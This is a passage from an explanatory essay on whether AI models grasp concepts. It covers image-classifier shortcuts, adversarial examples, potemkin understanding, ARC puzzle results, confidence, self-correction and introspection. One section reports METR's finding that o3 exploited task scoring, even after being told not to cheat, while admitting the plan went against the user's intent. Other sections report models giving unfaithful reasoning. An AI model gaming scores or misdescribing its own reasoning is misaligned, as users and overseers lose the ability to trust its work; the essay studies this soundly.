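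Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) applied the test suggested by the white strawberries to image classifiers, using pictures whose shape and texture came from different objects. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. When people chose one of the two objects, they went by shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet went by texture about 78% of the time. The researchers then trained a network of the same design on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. That network went by shape about 81% of the time.

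The first network may not have made a mistake, because a cat's outline filled with elephant skin isn't clearly a cat. But the result does show that the network's correct answers about ordinary cats depended heavily on fur. Training on ordinary photographs hadn't favored shape over fur, because the cats in them had both.

Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious", or the resulting solutions "shortcuts", if a system used enough of them to match human understanding. A reasonable answer is that a correlation is a shortcut if it fails somewhere that matters to the people using the concept. The correlation with the marker on the X-ray, for example, fails at the next hospital. A correlation that held in every case anyone cared about would be hard to call a shortcut.

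### Changes too small to see

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a network change its label for a picture by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. In a well-known example from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), a network correctly classified a picture of a panda, but after an invisible change it classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. The change affected nothing we would consider relevant to being a panda, so this looks like very strong evidence that the network lacked the concept.

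Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Suppose a network has to sort pictures into two classes, which we label $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ assigns a number to each picture $x$. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robust if this remains true after the most damaging small alteration $\delta$ to each picture:

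$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, photographs of cats may contain a faint pixel pattern that people don't notice and that a tiny alteration can reverse.

To test this, the researchers altered pictures until a network gave each one a new, randomly chosen label, and then saved the pictures under those labels. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a second network on these pictures alone. Nearly all the labels would have looked wrong to a person, but the second network was right about 63% of the time on ordinary photographs of ten kinds of things, compared with 10% for guessing. To recognize cats, for example, it must have learned from faint patterns in the altered pictures labelled "cat" that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

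So when a network labels the altered dog a cat, it may be responding to a pattern that does indicate cats, and its answer is wrong only by our standard, which ignores that pattern. But Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 that he could construct alterations that changed a network's labels without carrying any useful information about the new class, so some of these errors seem to be plain defects.

Our standard is still the relevant one, because people chose the labels by what they saw. But the experiment helps show whether the network misapplied our concept or applied a different one. The patterns that produce its wrong answers also help produce its right ones, so the wrong answers aren't lapses in an otherwise human way of recognising cats.

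Recognising something in an unusual way doesn't mean having a different concept of it. Someone who can't see red might find ripe strawberries by their smell, and a scented candle might fool her, but she would change her mind when she touched it. The classifier has no other way to check. People who have no time to check are also easier to fool. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that image alterations designed to mislead several networks at once also affected how people classified pictures they saw for less than a tenth of a second.

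### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Language models, unlike the strawberry classifier, can explain what a concept covers. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyming scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. They argue that no human would give this combination of answers, and call it a potemkin, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

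Their argument concerns what justifies exams. Let $X$ be everything one could say or ask about a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that might be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that marks each item in $X$ as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. An examiner can't check every item. But people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way. So there can be a small set of questions $S$, called a keystone, such that for every interpretation $f$ that a human might have,

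$$\text{if } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must then understand the concept. A language model might misunderstand it in ways no person would and still answer the same questions correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This condition is slightly too strong, because an exam would also be valid if models had misunderstandings that people don't, but each one led to a wrong answer on the exam. Showing that this is the case would require evidence other than a model's exam score.

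The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, treating a correct definition as the main sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misjudged whether something was an example of it about 27.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed 40% of the time both when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions and when asked to edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

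These errors could come from consistent misconceptions, like that of the person with the 5-8-5 haikus. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them separately whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. A model that was correctly applying a different concept would be consistent, so a consistent misconception doesn't explain GPT-4o's errors well. That explanation is harder to rule out for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which contradicted itself in only about 1.5% of cases. But when o3-mini wrote its own exam questions, answered them and graded the answers, about a third of its grades were wrong, assuming its answers were as intended.

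A post called *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much, that the study has no human baseline, and that doubling the error rates makes the models look worse. Mancoridis and colleagues do report the classification errors as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. But the post also halves the error rates for producing and editing examples, which the researchers had not doubled, so it understates those errors.

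A more serious problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues say people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes in their examples, but didn't measure how often people make them. There is evidence that people produce potemkins too. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, Gary Lupyan (2013) found that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number and reject long, thin triangles as triangles. Some of these adults could state exactly what makes a number odd or a shape a triangle. We don't conclude that they lack the concept of an odd number, because they would presumably admit the mistake if someone pointed to the last digit.

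Some of the models' errors may also have had little to do with the concepts. A language model receives written tokens rather than sounds, so it could have the concept of rhyme and still be wrong about whether two words rhyme. The examples of psychological bias included 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about some of them. Even so, it would be surprising if people who had just defined these concepts correctly failed to produce an example 40% of the time. Requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition changed the models' later performance only modestly.

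Wittgenstein would not have treated a definition as sufficient evidence of understanding even in people, since someone can have a formula in mind without being able to use it. The study gives a good reason to test how models use concepts as well as how they explain them. It is weaker evidence about current models, because developers have since replaced all the ones it tested.

### Which rule a model went on by

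The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles that resemble Wittgenstein's lessons. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues, introduced easier puzzles of this kind, grouped around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three new grids each, for 480 tests in all. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported a large gap between GPT-4 and people on these puzzles.

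Two years later the gap in scores had mostly closed. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked each model to state its rule, and compared it with the one the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. A person wrote almost exactly that. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a complicated rule about the least frequent numbers but still got the right answer.

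The table shows the results when the models received the grids as numbers and could run code. The last column gives the share of correct answers for which the solver's stated rule was wrong or not the intended one.

| Solver | Correct answers | Correct answers with another rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
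| People | 73% | about 7% |

The human figure is uncertain, because the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% or so of people's correct answers. If none of those people had found the intended rule, the human figure would be about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real difference may be smaller than the one in the table.

People also saw pictures, while the models saw numbers. The designers used the numbers only as names for colours and gave their order no meaning, but that order was as much a part of the models' input as position was. A person given only the numbers might well notice that 3 comes before 7. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, and reply that they are challenging the inference from high scores to humanlike abstraction. Their evidence against that inference is good. It is less clear whether the models made a mistake, since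 their rules often fitted everything they had been shown.

When the models received pictures instead, their scores understated what they had grasped. With code available, o3 produced the correct grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. In many of these cases, the model had apparently found the rule but failed to carry it out, sometimes because it misjudged the size of the grid.

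A model can state a rule that it didn't use to reach its answer, as Claude's explanation of its addition showed. Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the answers in over 90% of the cases they checked, so the rules are useful but inconclusive evidence of how the models worked. When the researchers ran part of the test three times, though, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. A model with a different concept would need to apply it fairly consistently, and many of these models' rules seem too unstable for that.

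More test grids per puzzle make consistency easier to measure. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the grids correctly. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had had the same 63.5% chance of getting every grid right, it would have got all ten right in about 1% of puzzles. So it handled some puzzles much more reliably than others. But in about 70% of them it got some grids right and others wrong. It could have found the intended rule but sometimes misapplied it, or found another rule that agrees with the intended one on some grids. For a much smaller network, the study's results support the second explanation. Trained on three examples of each puzzle, this network completely solved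 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, which exclude many more of the wrong rules, it solved 58%.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared the activity that different puzzles produced inside Qwen3.5-27B. In the layer where this grouping was strongest, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, produced more similar activity than other puzzles 73% of the time. For puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts, the figure was 64.5%, and chance would give 50%. The model's grouping therefore differs somewhat from the designers', though the researchers haven't shown that the model relies on it. The study's main results include no human scores, and it wouldn't be fair to require ten correct grids out of ten without knowing how often people manage that.

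*PotARCin* (2026) applies the potemkin idea to these puzzles. It treats producing the right grid as only one use of a rule and also tests models on other uses of the same rule.

### What near-perfect scores settle

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of Chollet's puzzles. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0% on it. Later that year ARC Prize, which runs the tests, scored the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and in September OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

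ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small computer games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. When it appeared in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%, although people had solved every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many moves a player needs. If a good human player needs 10 moves for a level and a model needs 100, the model scores 1% for that level, because the test squares the ratio. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games by this measure.

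ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, each with a different harness (the software that connects the model to the game). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Because the weights were the same in both tests, most of what Astra lost with the standard harness must have been due to limits on what it could keep track of, not an inability to work out the rules, just as people do badly at long sums without paper.

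A harness can also give a model too much help. The Decoder reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on one game using a harness people had built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the understanding behind the 97.1% presumably belonged to the people who built the harness. Astra's second harness, by contrast, contains nothing about particular games.

These results remove a common argument against neural networks. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes critics who accept that language models do impressive things, but point to simple problems that people can solve and models can't, and infer that the impressive ability is not what it seems. It names ARC-AGI as probably the best-known source of such problems. Nobody can now argue from these puzzles that a network can't find a new rule from a few examples or moves and apply it to new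 cases.

The high scores also make unintended rules less likely. A wrong rule only has to give the right answer once or twice in a grid puzzle, but a player who misunderstands a game's mechanics will usually find that a later move fails. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, which would be difficult if it had often misunderstood the rules. Its notes described the games' objects and mechanics in its own compact notation, which is unlike anything most people would write but can still describe the right rules.

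It is less certain how far the ability extends. Developers of recent models knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 and could train for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less on a private collection of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. One private test of one model isn't much evidence, but the results are consistent with training having taught the model a lot specifically about games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

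The rules in ARC-AGI-3 are also fixed, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that the real world is more open-ended. No program determines the right answer for a concept such as gift, so even a perfect player of these games could misjudge whether an expensive present to an official was a gift or a bribe. A correct grid in ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show which rule produced it. Beger and colleagues found preliminary signs that models also exploit the numbers that stand for colours in ARC-AGI-2, but they didn't test the models that now score above 90%.

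## Whether a system can recognise its own misapplications

A program marks the answers to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so a model's score doesn't depend on whether the model can tell its right grids from its wrong ones. Ginsborg and Brandom would say that the score leaves out something important. If understanding includes treating some responses as right and others as misplaced, then whether an answer is right should at least sometimes make a difference inside the system. It makes no difference inside a thermometer, which shows a wrong temperature in exactly the same way as a right one.

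A pupil who has to add 68 and 57 may doubt beforehand that she will get it right. After writing 115, she may see that it is wrong. She may change it to 125 because she notices that she forgot to carry, rather than because the teacher frowned. She may also refuse to hand in an answer that she knows is wrong. These four abilities don't always go together. For example, a boy may copy his neighbour's work even though he knows that this isn't what the teacher asked for.

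### Doubting an answer in advance

Doubt is useful only if it is greater where mistakes are more likely. To measure this, researchers ask for a confidence $C$ between 0 and 1, and record $Z = 1$ if the answer is right and $Z = 0$ if it is wrong. The confidence is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C) = C,$$

so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why calibration isn't enough. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and reports 60% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A second measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

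In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models did improve.

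In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine tasks in turn, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. All the models kept predicting that they would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still began to decline more tasks, and by the fifth it accepted only about half of those offered, which raised its profits. Its failures seem to have made it more cautious, but it did not become better at telling which tasks it could do.

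Overconfidence of this kind persists. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that models working at a computer's command line overestimated their success rates by 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) to 38 points (the small model Qwen3.5-9B). On a harder set of tasks, they lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

People aren't obviously better at recognising their own mistakes. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had 502 people and two chatbots predict American football games, then estimate how many of their predictions would come true. The people's estimates were off by 15.7 percentage points on average and ChatGPT's by 9.4. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* notes that people tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, and finds that three models' confidence depended less on difficulty.

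*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims that language models entirely lack metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, and that "I'm not sure" is only a phrase they produce. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this claim in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o factual questions with four possible answers and measured its confidence by the rescaled probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions again and allowed it to decline. It declined 56.6% of them, mostly those on which its confidence had been low. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer.

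The researchers also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, much as Anthropic's researchers had amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When they pushed the activity towards a pattern typical of low confidence, the model declined 66.5% of the questions. When they pushed it the other way, the model declined 7.0%. The pattern therefore affects whether the model answers, not just how it words its confidence. But the researchers had found the pattern by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its answer over declining with questions where that preference was weak, so the pattern may reflect willingness to answer as much as the likelihood of being right.

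### Detecting a mistake afterwards

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence in each answer. Each model then saw its own answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every test, so their choices partly depended on correctness. But their stated confidence predicted whether they would stand by an answer considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

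Some difference of this sort would arise even if stated confidence were an honest estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence would perfectly predict which answers it withheld, however poor its estimates were. To allow for this, Kumaran used the probabilities that four of the models had assigned to the possible answers, which predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did. He removed from the stated confidence whatever it shared with those probabilities. What remained still predicted which answers the models would withhold, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted which were right no better than chance. When such a model gives a stated confidence of 90%, a large part of that figure reflects its tendency to give the answer rather than withhold it.

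Training can tie a model's stated confidence more closely to correctness. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that penalised confident mistakes, after which the model stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers. The model apparently already had information about whether its answers were likely to be wrong, and training taught it to use that information when stating its confidence.

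Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people revised their estimates of their own scores after finishing a task. A person who expected to get 18 questions right and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 afterwards. The chatbots in the study didn't adjust their estimates in this way.

These studies measure doubt about whole answers. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked at whether models correct a particular mistake, and whether it matters whose mistake it appears to be. He wrote an error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either into a user's message or into the model's own unfinished response, and let the model continue. If $p_{\text{own}}$ and $p_{\text{user}}$ are the proportions of cases in which the model then reaches the right answer, its blind spot is

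$$1 - \frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{user}}}.$$

A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 40% of those in its own responses would have a blind spot of 50%. For 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models could evidently recognise many errors that they left uncorrected in their own responses.

Tsui thinks the blind spot comes from the training data. Sample answers written for training are usually polished. In the ordinary collections he examined, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while in collections made for training reasoning models it contained between 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced one model's blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had only a small blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting errors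 in their own responses than in a user's.

The test is somewhat unfair to ordinary models. A model that stops after a finished sentence in its own response has not exactly endorsed that sentence, whereas a user's message calls for a reply. The models also hadn't made these mistakes themselves. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but presented the errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In many of the other cases, the models may not have known the right answer.

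### Revising for the right reason

Early work on self-correction often asked a model to check its answer and improve it. *AhaPro* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that this was unreliable without outside feedback, and that models sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. In the same year, Tyen and colleagues found that models corrected their reasoning better when told where the error was. A review by Kamoi and colleagues, which *Cross-Context Review* (2026) discusses, found no convincing case of a model correcting itself with feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction. Later researchers trained models to correct themselves, rewarding them over several attempts at a problem.

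Reasoning models often write something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" in the middle of a solution, as if they had noticed a mistake. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined over a million solutions to mathematics problems, crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. The models changed their approach midway in about 6.3% of the solutions, and those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest. This doesn't by itself show that reconsidering does harm, since a model may reconsider most often when it is already struggling. But the changes didn't reliably help even when the model was very uncertain.

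Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 8.4 points when the researchers themselves prompted the model to try again whenever it was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Tsui similarly found that adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. So these models could often do better when prompted to reconsider, but they were poor at choosing when to reconsider. The models that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained were small, and larger ones may choose better.

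When a model corrects an answer, the reason it gives may not be what led to the correction. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the question and then write out reasoning that justified it on other grounds, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and found that a model could still reach the right answer. If damaging a step doesn't change the conclusion, the conclusion probably didn't depend on that step.

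Models can give unfaithful explanations even when no cue has been planted in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one building is taller than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with plausible but different reasons each time. Models that reason at length before answering did this less, but still did it. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though the test used only one kind of cue. Anthropic's 2025 paper on the subject is titled *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and Claude's schoolbook explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is a simple example of what the title describes.

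### Reports on internal states

If a model's explanations can be wrong about its own workings, researchers need a way to check them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put known patterns into the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. One pattern came from comparing the model's activity on text in capital letters with its activity on other text. When Lindsey added it, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the pattern. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named such patterns only about 20% of the time, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that they almost never reported one that wasn't there.

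Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register the state before describing it, rather than just produce a word that the state makes likely. He has only indirect evidence that his models meet this last condition.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model came closer to recognising a mistake. He put the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, and when asked about it, the model said it was an accident. But if he had also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model said it had intended the word. The word suited the conversation equally badly both times, so the model's answer depended partly on whether its earlier activity matched the word. People make a similar distinction when they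 say that a word slipped out. But disowning a slip is different from judging that a word is wrong for the case, since someone who calls a goose a swan usually meant to say "swan".

Another, less flattering explanation of the results is that some models detect only that something is unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) supports this, reporting that some models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a matching change to the text they receive. It also finds that open models may register an added pattern internally while denying it in what they write. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which brief training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, so a model's failure to report a state may only reflect a lack of training. Some of these abilities seem to be improving. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5 could describe its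 decision processes about as well as people could, and that GPT-4o could not.

### Recognising a standard without acting on it

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes obtained high scores on programming and research tasks by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. After o3 had produced a plan to do this, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted.

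METR told o3 in advance not to cheat on one task, but this made little difference. o3 still planned an exploit in most attempts, and in 14 of 20 when the instructions described the work as helping scientists with real consequences. Exploits appeared in only 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but eventually appeared in every run of one research task.

A system can therefore classify a response as misplaced and still give it. METR asked its question after the plan was complete, so the answers don't show that o3 had classified the plan this way while making it, or that the judgement influenced what o3 did. It might have judged its plan as it would have judged someone else's.

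Someone can understand a standard and still act against it, as a pupil does who copies a neighbour's work knowing what the teacher asked for. o3 could identify the violation but tolerated it, which is better evidence that it wasn't committed to the user's standard, in Haugeland's sense, than that it didn't understand it. It seems to have aimed for a high score instead, which METR thinks training had probably rewarded. METR paid its human testers more for better scores, yet knew of only one who had exploited the scoring in this way. The testers had easier ways to cheat, however, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

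### What Ginsborg and Brandom would make of the results

Ginsborg's child finds 42 fitting as she says it, before anyone asks her. The closest parallel in these experiments is a state Kumaran found in Gemma 4, another open model from Google. He trained probes on the model's activity immediately after it answered, before any mention of the option to withhold the answer. One probe predicted whether the model would later keep its answer, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

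The weak connection with correctness is not a decisive objection on Ginsborg's account, because a child who says 43 may find it just as fitting. But evidence is still needed that the state depends on what came before, as the child's attitude does. A model that is generally confident might stand by any answer. Researchers could test this by giving a model one series that goes up to 40 by twos and another that goes up to 40 by fives, and then continuing both with 42. If the state appeared after the first 42 but not after the second, it would at least depend on the preceding series, as the child's attitude does.

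Brandom requires a speaker to hold her own claims to the standard she applies to other people's. The ordinary models in Tsui's experiment resemble the girl when she corrects her brother but not yet herself, and the reasoning models have largely passed that stage. A speaker should also change her mind only when she has a reason to. Learning that the lamp is red gives her a reason to doubt the colour of the flower, but being asked whether she is sure does not. The early models that gave up right answers when told to check them changed their answers without a reason. People also back down when a teacher frowns, and it is hard to say how much worse the models were without figures for how often people do this.

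No single response could show that a system has Ginsborg's attitude, since someone could train a parrot to give the same response. A long and varied record would be better evidence. It might show that the system doubts the answers it is likely to get wrong, changes its answers in response to good objections but not bad ones, and withholds a wrong answer even when giving it would be rewarded. We credit children with the attitude on this kind of evidence. Someone who thinks the attitude is a feeling could still deny that the system has it, but she couldn't inspect a child's feelings either.

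A model's expressions of doubt about its own answers are weaker evidence of real doubt than a child's, because the model learned the words from people who had such doubts. Copying is a harder explanation to defend when the doubts concern mistakes that people don't make. GPT-5, for example, made extra errors on sums with numbers whose digit count wasn't a multiple of three. If its confidence had fallen for just those sums, it could hardly have copied that doubt from human writers.

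## Whether sharing our sense of similarity requires a body

Dreyfus thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had a body and needs like ours, because our bodies and needs affect which things we find similar. A model from psychology makes this claim more precise, and researchers have since measured how closely similarity in trained systems matches people's judgements of similarity.

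### The exemplar model

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the exemplar model in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky generalised it in the 1980s. It is a precise version of the idea that people classify a new thing by comparing it with examples they remember. If $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in the new case and $y_i$ its value in a stored example, the similarity of the two cases is

$$s(x,y) = \exp\left(-c\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-y_i|\right).$$

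The weight $w_i$ determines how much a difference in feature $i$ counts, and the weights add up to 1. The number $c$ determines how steeply similarity falls as the differences grow. Identical cases have a similarity of 1. The probability that someone puts the new case in category $A$ is that category's share of the total similarity:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in A} s(x,y)}{\sum_{\text{all } y} s(x,y)}.$$

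Take a version of the tank story in which the Army photographed its tanks under cloud and the empty forest in sunshine. Describe each photograph by two numbers, the first being 1 if there is a tank and the second being 1 if it is cloudy. The learner has stored one photograph of each kind, (1,1) and (0,0). It then receives a photograph of a tank in sunshine, (1,0). This differs from the first stored photograph only in the weather and from the second only in the tank. With $c = 2$, the results are:

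| Weight on tank | Weight on weather | Similarity to tank under cloud | Similarity to empty forest in sun | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$ | $e^{-1.8} = 0.17$ | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $e^{-1} = 0.37$ | $e^{-1} = 0.37$ | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $e^{-1.8} = 0.17$ | $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$ | 0.17 |

The stored examples are the same in every row, so the weights alone determine whether the learner classifies the new photograph as a tank. Raising $c$ to 10 would make the learner almost certain in the first and last rows, but its answers in those rows would still be opposite.

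The important question is therefore where the weights come from, and one possible source is more examples. Suppose the learner also stores a tank in sunshine and an empty forest under cloud. Even with the bad weights in the last row, the probability of "tank" rises from 0.17 to 0.55. The learner can now also detect that its weights are bad, because sorting by whether there is a tank gets all four photographs right, while sorting by the weather gets two wrong. Both methods worked perfectly with only two photographs. Nosofsky suggested that people shift weight towards the features that help them sort correctly.

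So Dreyfus has to claim that, for ordinary concepts, examples never fully determine the weights, and that our bodies and needs determine the rest. He could add that the model starts from a list of features. In this case, somebody had already picked out the tank and the weather from everything else in the photographs.

### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that anything is similar to anything else in some respect. A strawberry and a tank are both heavier than a feather and smaller than the moon. Calling two things similar therefore tells us very little until we know in what respect. Goodman's example is luggage at an airport. A spectator might group the bags by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns each bag and where it is going.

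In the exemplar model, choosing the respects in which things are similar means choosing the features and their weights. If we chose these by looking at how someone sorts things, and then explained her sorting by saying that she puts similar things together, the explanation would be circular. The model explains her sorting only if the weights we estimate from some of her choices predict her other choices. Researchers can test this for both people and machines.

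One way to measure people's sense of similarity is to show them three objects and ask which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains how the third object affects the way people compare the other two. If the third object is a table, a tomato and milk go together, since both are food. If it is wine, the milk may go with the wine instead, since both are drinks. Over millions of choices, each object appears alongside many others, so researchers can work out which features usually matter to people.

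### Odd-one-out choices by people and models

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. GPT-3.5 then did the same task using the objects' names and short descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision did it using photographs.

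For the people and for each model, the researchers found 66 numbers per object that best predicted the choices, treating objects with high numbers on the same dimensions as similar. They did not decide in advance what the dimensions would represent, but labelled each one afterwards by looking at the objects that scored highest on it, using labels such as "animal-related" or "food-related". Of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. This is substantial agreement, although 0.4 is a lenient threshold, since two dimensions with that correlation share only 16% of their variance.

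People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, but neither model had dimensions for particular colours. The models divided objects more finely by kind. GPT-3.5, for example, separated frozen treats from hot drinks and livestock from wild animals. In some cases people chose the odd one out based on redness, while GPT-3.5 chose based on whether the objects were protective.

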